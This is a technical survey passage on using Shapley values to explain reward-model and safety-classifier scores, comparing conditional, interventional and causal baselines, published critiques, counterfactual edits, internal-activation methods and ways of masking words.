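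Filling a gap in the middle of a text is harder than continuing it, because chatbots write from left to right and the missing words also have to fit what comes after them. Exact sampling would mean generating whole responses and keeping only those that contain the right units in the right places, and almost none would. In practice, someone would prompt a language model to fill the gaps, and its text might differ from what the chatbot would have written.

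Filling gaps with plausible text also takes a lot of computation. Twenty sentences and 100 random orders give about 2,000 coalitions to score. With ten samples for each, explaining one response would take 20,000 rewrites and 20,000 calls to the reward model. That might be acceptable for an audit of a few important cases but not for training, where each step needs attributions for a new batch of responses.

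Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer a cheaper method. (The data manifold is roughly the set of realistic inputs.) They train a second model g to predict the first model's output from partial inputs, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - g(x_S)\big|^2$$

This error is smallest when g(x_S) equals the conditional expectation, so g learns v(S) directly, without any generated filler. In their experiments, g needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as sampling did and was more accurate. On survey data about drug use, where they could calculate the lowest possible error as 0.0436, g reached 0.0441, their sampler 0.0536 and Lundberg and Lee's shortcut 0.0634.

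For a reward model, one could hide random parts of many responses and train a second network to predict each full response's score from the parts left visible. This network would need to be trained only once for each reward model, and evaluating each coalition would then take a single call. But any systematic errors in the second network would carry over into the attributions and be hard to notice.

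### The filler model affects the attributions

Suppose a response solves a maths problem step by step and ends with the correct answer, and the reward model gives 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we hide the answer, a strong language model might work it out from the steps 95% of the time, so the coalition would score 3.8 on average. A weak one might work it out 30% of the time, for an average of 1.2. Removing the answer therefore lowers the score by 0.2 points with the strong model and 2.8 with the weak one, even though the response and the reward model are the same. As language models improve, they will recover more of what we hide, and conditional Shapley will give less credit to anything that follows from the rest of the response.

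Using the model that wrote the response as q makes sense for training, but an auditor may have responses from people or from several chatbots, and then it's unclear whose alternatives to use.

Existing methods for text mostly simplify the sampling. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) replaces one token at a time with substitutes from BERT and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by each substitute's probability. This is the conditional expectation for a single gap, but Shapley values also need coalitions with many gaps. *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills several gaps with fluent text, but it generates only one version for each coalition, which is meant to be either neutral or likely to change the classifier's label. It reports that its explanations are more stable and plausible than those from random changes. However, text written to change the label isn't a sample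 of what would normally appear there, so the classifier's scores for that text don't estimate v(S).

The filler may also introduce unintended changes. If the language model writes more polished prose than the original author, replacing a weak sentence could raise the score for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content. *RATE* (2024) addresses a similar problem in measuring how an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward score. A language model rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites helps cancel the unintended changes, because the language model wrote both.

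The filler is hard to check. To test their rewrites, He and colleagues had two language models rate them from 1 to 10 on 50 pairs of responses, using two to reduce dependence on a single judge. But one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites. Frye and colleagues' squared error is a more objective check. It involves hiding parts of real responses, using the filler to estimate the full responses' scores, and comparing the estimates with the actual scores.

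*MotionBench-XAI* (2026) recommends testing the filler separately for each way of dividing the input. On a set of heart recordings, one filler could reconstruct a missing lead (one of several simultaneous signals) from the others but could not reliably reconstruct a missing stretch of time. Similarly, a filler that handles single words well might do badly with whole paragraphs. If no filler passes the test, the paper advises ignoring the dependence between features, because an exact answer that ignores it is more useful than a wrong answer to the conditional question.

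### The problem with splicing

Frye and colleagues' main argument for conditional Shapley is that the alternative relies on how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. To demonstrate this, they created examples of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the examples, the numbers were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the rest, the first five were close to one of these values and the other 15 were close to the other. A detector learned to identify these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five numbers.

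Filling absent numbers from random examples made a quarter of the explanations fail this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds fail when it had the most. Conditional Shapley made far fewer errors. Random filling causes errors because combining a row of 0s with a row of 1s creates a new outlier, and the detector reacts to it. A reward model that penalises incoherence could react the same way to spliced responses. Almost every coalition would then score badly, and the attributions would mostly describe how the reward model treats nonsense.

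Their other example concerns hidden discrimination. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but the average attribution for sex dropped to zero with random filling. The network could keep its old behaviour by relying on other features related to sex. Conditional Shapley gave similar explanations for both networks.

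This happens because conditional Shapley evaluates a model only on realistic inputs, so any two models that agree on all of those inputs get the same attributions. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because the two networks discriminate to about the same extent, but it is less attractive to someone who wants to know how the networks differ.

### Credit for words the reward model ignores

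Sundararajan and Najmi's example makes the opposite case. A model takes two numbers, x and y, and returns y². It never uses x. The data contain three combinations, where ε is a tiny probability:

| Probability | x | y | Output y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, so explaining the output of 25 for the input (5, 5) means dividing the difference of 22.5 between x and y. Only one combination has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to know that y is 5 and the output is 25. Knowing only y is also enough to know the output. Whichever number comes first in the order therefore gets all 22.5, and the second gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each number 11.25, so x gets half the credit even though changing it would never change the output.

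Something similar could happen with a polite opening. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores everything else. Half of all responses open with "Happy to help!", and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Now take a correct response with the polite opening. The middle column treats the absent unit as unknown. The last column fills it from a random response, whatever the other unit says:

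| Units kept | Unknown | Filled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Opening | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Answer | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Value of opening** | **0.4** | **0** |
| **Value of answer** | **1.2** | **1.6** |

Deleting the opening would leave the score at exactly 4, yet conditional Shapley gives the opening a quarter of the 1.6 points. An auditor could easily conclude, mistakenly, that politeness raises the reward model's score.

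This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, where the opening does make a difference. Adding it to the empty coalition raises the score from 2.4 to 3.2. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish two functions, the model f and the value function v. A conditional v depends on the data as well as on f, so a property of f need not carry over to v. Their linear model of diabetes used only 3 of 10 features, but conditional Shapley also gave credit to the 7 unused ones.

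The claim that linearity also fails is less clear, because its example changes the list of features between models. If the model y² is explained with y as its only feature, y gets 22.5. A second model, which returns x, gives y nothing. For the sum of the two models, each feature gets 13.25, whereas adding y's two attributions gives 22.5. But if we keep both features throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity therefore holds as long as the list of features and the data stay the same. The example shows that adding an unused feature to the list can change the attributions of the others.

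Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of features to explain, it got credit and the other features got less.

### Intervening on the input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that filling gaps at random was the right method. They distinguish the features of a real object from the values entered into the model. Age and income may be related in the world, but changing the age entered into a program doesn't change the income entered. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set it to its value without changing the distribution of the other inputs.

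The absent inputs then keep their usual relationships with one another but not with the inputs in S. This is random baseline Shapley with baselines drawn from the data. Many papers call it interventional or marginal Shapley, and Frye and colleagues call it "off-manifold". Lundberg and Lee's software used it only as an approximation to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is correct but was justified for the wrong reason. They therefore think that attempts to improve it, including the one by Aas and colleagues, make it worse.

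Their reasoning fits reward models well in one respect. Anyone can edit the opening of a response without changing the answer, and the reward model will score the result. The interventional values for the polite response describe that experiment correctly. By the same reasoning, the entry for sex in the census example should get zero because the retrained network ignores it, and the features that stand in for sex should get the credit.

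But some replacements fit the surrounding text better than others. "Happy to help!" followed by a wrong answer is still a readable response, whereas filling the gap in "I like apples" with a random word might produce "I because apples". Interventional Shapley is therefore easier to defend when the units can stand on their own, such as an opening or a complete piece of advice, and the filler comes from another response to the same prompt.

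Simulations on both sides do little to settle the dispute, because each group measured error against the quantity that its own method estimates. Both groups used linear models with correlated features. Aas and colleagues measured error against the true conditional Shapley values, and found that random filling did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation was above 0.05. Janzing and colleagues took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what interventional Shapley gives, and found larger errors for the conditional version.

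### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues propose that both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. They describe interventional Shapley as "true to the model" and conditional Shapley as "true to the data". The two agree when features are independent, but when they aren't, conditional Shapley spreads credit across related features. In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and each feature averages zero. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the last two both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

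They illustrate "true to the model" with loan applications. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the highest-ranked ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they used, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. Still, the interventional ranking is the right one for a rejected applicant who wants to know which entries to change.

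The "true to the data" example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first model was a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a related group and ignore the others. Conditional Shapley found more of the 40 true genes than interventional Shapley did, because it also credited genes related to the ones the model had picked. But training a different linear model, which spreads its weights across related genes, and applying interventional Shapley to it worked about as well. This took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the conditional values.

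More recent work mostly accepts that the two versions measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in real data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops methods for the conditional version but calls the choice "not a settled matter".

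### Separating the two effects

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits each conditional Shapley value into the effect of setting the feature itself and the effect of what it reveals about the features still unknown, so one can report both instead of choosing. When the polite opening comes first, setting it changes nothing, but learning about it raises the expected score by 0.8. When it comes second, both effects are zero. Averaged over the two orders, the opening's value of 0.4 comes entirely from its association with good answers, while the answer's value of 1.2 comes entirely from the answer itself.

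This would prevent the mistake about politeness, and it requires no knowledge beyond what conditional Shapley already needs. It doesn't quite recover the interventional values, though. The answer's direct part is 1.2 instead of 1.6, because the expected score has already risen when the opening comes first. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the separate parts aren't themselves Shapley values.

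Politeness and correctness can be associated for different reasons, and the decomposition doesn't distinguish between them. Careful writers might be polite and also get more answers right, in which case adding "Happy to help!" to a careless writer's response wouldn't improve the answer. A chatbot, however, generates its answer from text that includes the opening, so starting politely could itself lead to better answers. Causal versions of Shapley values try to account for this difference.

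The simplest one, from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the opening must come before the answer, each gets 0.8. In the paper's census example, sex had a relatively small conditional Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature once sex, age, race and native country had to come first. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a similar shift in a simulation. The genetic feature accounted for 0.11 of the variation in the outcome with interventional Shapley, 0.25 with conditional and 0.48 with asymmetric, while the total stayed at 0.88.

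Another version, called do-SHAP, defines v(S) as the expected outcome if someone intervened in the real process to set the features in S. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model of salaries. Education affects seniority, so giving someone a degree should change their expected seniority, but interventional Shapley ignores this effect. The degree shouldn't change their age, but conditional Shapley changes their expected age anyway if people with degrees differ in age from people without them. The paper's method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from data using statistical tests of independence.

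Nobody has a general causal graph for the words of a human-written response. For a chatbot, the order of writing provides one, since each token can affect only later ones. To score a coalition, we could let the chatbot write normally but force it to use the kept units when it reaches them. It then wouldn't have to fit each gap to the text that follows, but a sampled passage may clash with the next kept unit. If the 80% figure is the chatbot's own success rate after a polite opening, the opening would get 0.4, as with conditional Shapley. It would get zero in the case of the careful and careless writers.

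### Audits and studies of preference data

Interventional Shapley values are generally the better choice for auditing a reward model. Suppose one reward model scores only politeness and another scores only correctness, and in the dataset every response with a polite opening has a correct answer, while every other response has a wrong one. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the opening and the answer for both models. Interventional Shapley values give all the credit to the opening in the first model and to the answer in the second. This difference matters because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including combinations absent from the data, so a chatbot trained with the first model could learn to be polite and wrong.

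An important exception arises when an auditor wants to know whether a safety classifier treats users differently according to something that isn't a direct input, such as their nationality. Interventional Shapley will give that feature zero, but conditional Shapley can show that the scores depend on it through other features. Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find these other features.

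Conditional Shapley values are better suited to studying preference data, where a researcher wants to know which features of a response predict people's choices. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. They checked this on the drug-use survey by training 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten features, and measuring how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model.

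A reward model's predictions are only approximately right, so a researcher who has the preference data might do better to study the labels directly. Even with a perfect model, a positive Shapley value for polite openings would show only that they help predict which response people choose. To find out whether politeness affects the choice, the researcher would have to change the opening, keep the rest of the response the same and ask people to choose again.

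## The case that Shapley values are the wrong tool

Some critics argue that a single averaged number per unit can't answer most of the questions people ask about a model, even with a better baseline. They reject the assumption behind the baseline disputes that Shapley values are useful when the game is well chosen.

### Three classifiers with the same attributions

Suppose a prompt contains two suspicious phrases, and three safety classifiers all give it a score of 2. They differ in how they score the phrases separately:

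| Phrases kept | Separate effects | Joint effect | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of each phrase** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Drop in score if one phrase is deleted** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

Each phrase has a Shapley value of 1 in all three cases, so someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell the classifiers apart. The averaging removes the differences between them. The masking scheme doesn't cause this, because the table already has a score for every coalition.

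What's missing is the interaction between the phrases, v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅). It is 0 for separate effects, 2 for a joint effect and −2 when either phrase is enough. In longer texts, the interaction between two units can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over those possibilities:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

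In "I like apples", the interaction between "I" and "like" is 0.1 without "apples" and 0.3 with it, so the index is 0.2. It is −0.1 for "I" and "apples", and 0.1 for "like" and "apples".

Reporting these numbers next to the Shapley values would answer the objection for a short text. But twenty sentences already have 190 pairs, and an effect that depends on three units together gets spread over several pairs. It's also unclear how training could use the extra numbers, since each token needs a single reward.

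### Averaging over coalitions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to averaging marginal contributions. Each contribution measures the effect of adding a feature to one particular coalition, but they doubt that the average across coalitions is a sensible summary. They cite research that found people explain things by picking a few telling contrasts and ignoring the rest.

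One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a beetle with unusually long wings. The wings grow this way only at certain temperatures, and only if the beetle has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values would be 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, the same as for the classifier that required a victim and at least one of two threats. The temperature has the highest value, but a reader can't tell from the 2/3 that it was necessary or that one mutation would have been enough.

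Another complaint is that adding a redundant player changes how Shapley values divide the credit. If the prompt contained only one threat, the threat and the victim would each get 1/2. A second threat that does the same job raises the victim's value to 2/3 and lowers the combined value of the threats to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues derive this shift for a duplicated feature in a dataset, and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give different results. In text, the choice of units can have the same effect. Two threats in neighbouring sentences count as two players if the units are sentences, but as one if they are paragraphs.

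Defenders can reply that the averaging follows from the axioms, but Kumar and colleagues dispute one of those axioms, additivity. They quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" and say that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning. Without additivity, the other axioms would allow giving dummies nothing and dividing the total equally among the other units, so each token in "I like apples" would get 0.7.

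They agree that this equal split would be useless for a model that just adds up separate effects, but they think Shapley values are equally uninformative for some other models. One example is a model that multiplies two independent features, each of which averages zero. If the features are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add only 1.

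This example is less convincing for text, because a phrase has no size and is either kept or replaced. If two phrases raise a score only when they appear together, splitting the credit evenly seems fine. Additivity also has a clear meaning when a company averages two reward models, and Young's theorem gives the same values without assuming additivity.

But these replies don't explain why an auditor would want to divide up the score at all. Kumar and colleagues list questions data scientists might have, such as whether a model relies on spurious correlations or has inappropriate biases. A fair division of one score doesn't directly answer either question. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

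### Predicting the effect of a change

People often want to know whether changing a feature would raise the output, but a Shapley value doesn't show this. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose output averages zero over the population. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2, and x has a Shapley value of 2. That person might conclude that raising x would raise the output further, but any change to x would lower it.

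Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, which is their word for efficient, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify.
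- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline at least sometimes lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the user's chance of being right about a rising model, in the worst case, and sensitivity is the same for a falling model. The theorem states that

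$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as a model that responds to a feature and one that ignores it.

The proof shows that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output over the baselines. One can therefore produce any attribution by changing the model far from the input while keeping it the same nearby. In the earlier example, "definitely" had a value of 1 because "Yes, definitely" scored 4 and "Yes, maybe" scored 3. The value would be the same whether "Yes, absolutely" scored 5 or 1.

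Those who think that the question changes with the baseline have a good reply. The value of 1 was meant to explain the difference from "Yes, maybe", and it does. The theorem also doesn't directly cover units that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features, but only if they can take more than a few values.

Even so, a similar problem remains for text. With two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it's added first, a, and its effect when it's added last, b. Deleting the unit lowers the score by b. Any Shapley value φ is compatible with any b, because a can always equal 2φ − b. The three classifiers above all have φ = 1, but their values of b are 1, 2 and 0. So an auditor can't work out from the Shapley value even how much the score would change if the unit were replaced by its baseline.

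A worst-case theorem might not matter much for real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, in both cases for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Answers based on SHAP or integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results count against SHAP, although questions about small changes favour local methods, and none of the datasets contained text.

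They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In one example, detecting whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark with a 90% success rate takes roughly 20,000 queries, even if one assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. Many questions about text take fewer queries to answer. An auditor who wants to know how a reward model would score a response without its hedge can delete the hedge and score the response again.

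### The polite refusal

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors argue more specifically that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing the values of those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it, and irrelevant otherwise.

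Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. Their features have no names, but the model could be a reward model that looks at whether a response refuses a request and whether it is polite:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | 1 | 1 |
| **Complies** | 1.5 | −0.5 |

We want to explain the score of 1 for a polite refusal. All four kinds of response are equally likely, and a coalition's score is the average over the responses that match the known features:

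| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| It refuses | 1 |
| It is polite | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Refusing adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Politeness adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. Politeness therefore gets all the credit, even though every refusal scores 1 and being polite makes no difference to this response's score. Conditional and interventional Shapley values agree here because the two features are independent, so switching between them doesn't fix this.

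Such cases aren't rare among small functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value of all for at least one input. Across individual predictions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases. But most of these functions are nothing like a trained reward model, so we can't infer from these percentages how often an audit would run into the problem.

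One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that early advocates of Shapley values claimed more for them. They wrote that features with identical influence on a prediction get equal contributions, and that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have. But these advocates didn't define "influence" or "effect". Politeness affects the scores of responses that comply, so it isn't a dummy, and giving it credit doesn't violate any axiom.

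Separating the baselines, as Merrick and Taly recommend, makes it clearer what happened:

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Value of refusing | Value of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, complies | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Polite, complies | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rude, refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite, refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0.25** |

Refusing gets zero because two effects cancel. Compared with a polite response that complies, refusing lowers the score by half a point and politeness gets nothing, as the critics would want. But compared with a rude response that complies, politeness gets twice as much as refusing, even though refusing alone would have raised the score from −0.5 to 1. A good choice of baseline can therefore avoid the misleading result, but the auditor would need to know a lot about the model to make that choice. The critics are right that a large Shapley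 value doesn't mean the score currently depends on that unit.

### Changing the game

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function and kept Shapley's formula. Their main repair is to set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. For the polite refusal, this gives refusing a Shapley value of 1 and politeness a Shapley value of 0. They proved that with this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

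For numerical scores, someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.5 in their example, but this doesn't give the result they report. A polite response that complies scores 1.5, which is within 0.5 of 1, so politeness would also be sufficient and each feature would get a value of 0.5. Politeness is irrelevant only if the tolerance is below 0.5.

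The repair would probably work badly for reward models. If rewriting any one sentence of a long response could move the score by more than the tolerance, only the full response is sufficient, so every sentence gets the same value. nuSHAP, a practical version of the method, can check sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. But if no other response in the sample shares a sentence with this one, each sentence counts as sufficient by itself, so the values are equal again. The repaired values also can't be negative, so they could never show that a hedge lowered the score.

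A milder fix sets v(S) to the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. On six small decision trees, the ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs in total, and the modified tool never did. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no guarantee.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend the counterexamples to continuous models and compare nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two. This seems too strong, since the average overlap between the top features ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a simple dataset of iris flowers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also quote a defence of SHAP that appeals to its use in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg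 and Lee's paper, and reply, reasonably, that popularity can't establish rigour.

### Editing the response

If Shapley values don't reliably predict what an edit would do, an auditor can make the edit directly. Jiang and colleagues do this systematically for 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model finds the relevant words, then changes the text around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected response better.

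A rewrite that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. Counting the reversals over many comparisons shows which attributes a reward model is most sensitive to. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three public reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They report that it produces good counterfactuals and semifactuals, judged by how close the rewrites stay to the original and how much they differ from one another.

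Two rewrites would clear up the confusion about the polite refusal. Making it rude leaves the score at 1, and making it comply politely raises the score to 1.5. But testing one edit at a time misses phrases that are each enough on their own to block a prompt, and Shapley values handle that case better.

Contrastive edits also need a reference point. Whether a rewrite counts as a counterfactual depends on the other response's score, and the score change depends on what the language model wrote in place of the original words. But anyone can read both texts and judge whether the comparison is fair.

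### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach is to explain the score by the network's internal activity instead of by the words. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SARM, a reward model designed to allow this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. SARM passes its internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, and a final layer combines the active features into the reward score.

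If the final layer is linear, each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight, so calculating it doesn't require scoring incomplete text. Zhang, Shi and their co-authors report that SARM makes it possible to attribute rewards directly to features and to adjust the model when preferences change, and that it achieves better alignment performance than conventional reward models.

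SARM's reference point is an inactive feature, which is more natural than a row of blanks. But SARM explains scores in terms of features, and an auditor may still want to know which words activated a feature. Answering that with Shapley values would again require a baseline. SARM is also a different reward model from the one a company already uses, so it can't explain that model's scores.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that works on existing reward models. In most of these, the last step multiplies the network's final internal state by a fixed list of weights, w, called the reward head. The final state is the sum of the initial representation of the text, h₀, and what each layer adds through its attention step, aₗ, and its feed-forward step, mₗ. The score therefore splits into one term for each of these components (if one treats a final rescaling step as part of w):

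$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Nadaf applied this to two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. The last feed-forward step was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs that tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. Projecting the state at earlier layers onto w shows when a preference forms. In Skywork-Reward, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

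These contributions add up without any masking, but they didn't predict how much each component affected the score when Nadaf intervened on it. He used activation patching, which replaces one component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, and measured the change in score. The average rank correlation between the 64 components' contributions and their patching effects was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. It would be positive if large contributors were also important causes. For one pair of responses, the last feed-forward step contributed most to the score, but patching the first one had the largest effect.

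The test used only three pairs for each reward model, so the exact correlations mean little. The large effect of patching the first layer is also unsurprising, since every later layer then processes a mixture of two responses. But the result suggests that attributions can add up perfectly and still be a poor guide to causes, even when nobody has to choose a baseline.

Splitting a single score this way doesn't require a second response, although Nadaf mostly analyses differences within pairs. Patching does need a reference point, either another response or zeros in place of a component's activity. Either choice can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, so the software has an option to flag patched activity that looks unlike the activity on ordinary responses.

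## Whether a reward model can score text with parts missing

Splitting a response into 20 sentences gives 1,048,576 coalitions, and all but one of them are missing at least one sentence. These incomplete versions dominate the result because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. The comparison between the full response and the response minus one sentence gets only 5% of the weight in that sentence's Shapley value. If the response is split into 200 tokens instead, the share is 0.5%, and half of the weight falls on comparisons in which at least 100 tokens are missing.

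Someone who accepts any declared baseline can treat these scores as facts about the reward model. But an auditor usually wants to know what the model learned from people's preferences, and people never compared responses with half the words missing. Filling the gaps with sampled text would avoid the problem but takes a lot of computation, so in practice researchers hide words and hope the model treats them as absent.

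### Ways to hide a word

The main methods do different things to a sentence. Here they hide "like" in "I like apples":

| Method | Result | Grammar | Position of "apples" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | I apples | Broken | Moves forward | Shorter |
| Padding token | I (padding) apples | Broken | Same | Same |
| Attention masking | I apples, with a gap in the numbering | Broken | Same | Fewer tokens over the same span |
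| Mask token | I (mask) apples | An open slot, if the model has learned to read it that way | Same | Same |
| Neutral word | I have apples | Intact if the word fits | Same | About the same |

Deletion leaves only ordinary words, but it can change the meaning of the text. Suppose a response warns, "Do not mix bleach and ammonia." Without "not", the sentence is still grammatical but gives dangerous advice. A low score for that version gives "not" a high attribution, which seems fair. But "ammonia" is added before "not" in half of the orders, and in many of those it makes bad advice worse. It could therefore get a negative attribution even though it belongs to a correct warning.

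Developers add padding tokens to make the texts in a batch the same length, and they normally set the model to ignore these tokens. The model has therefore had little chance to learn how to handle a padding token that is in the middle of a sentence and isn't ignored.

Attention masking stops other tokens from using the hidden one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which tokens influence each other only through attention. Masking a token therefore has the same effect as deleting it, except that the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers unless the software renumbers them. Most reward models compute the score at the last token, so a closing token has to stay visible in every coalition.

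Neutral words keep the grammar intact more often, but they may themselves change a reward model's score. In Jiang and colleagues' chemistry example, changing "bonding types" to "some things" lowered the score, presumably because the advice became vague. The empty spaces in *SCAR* and the SHAP library's ellipsis have a similar weakness.

### Distortions that change the ranking

Broken text can get strange scores without spoiling the ranking of the units. To see when it does, write each coalition's score as

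$$v(S) = u(S) + e(S)$$

where u(S) is the score that a reliable judge of incomplete text would give, and e(S) is the distortion caused by the gaps. Nobody can observe u, but by additivity each attribution is the sum of the attributions for u and e.

Suppose a response has four phrases, and any gap lowers the score by 2 points, whichever phrases are missing. By symmetry, this adds 0.5 to each phrase's Shapley value. The phrases keep their ranking, but some values may change sign. A hedge whose value should be −0.3 gets 0.2, so an auditor looking for phrases that lowered the score would miss it.

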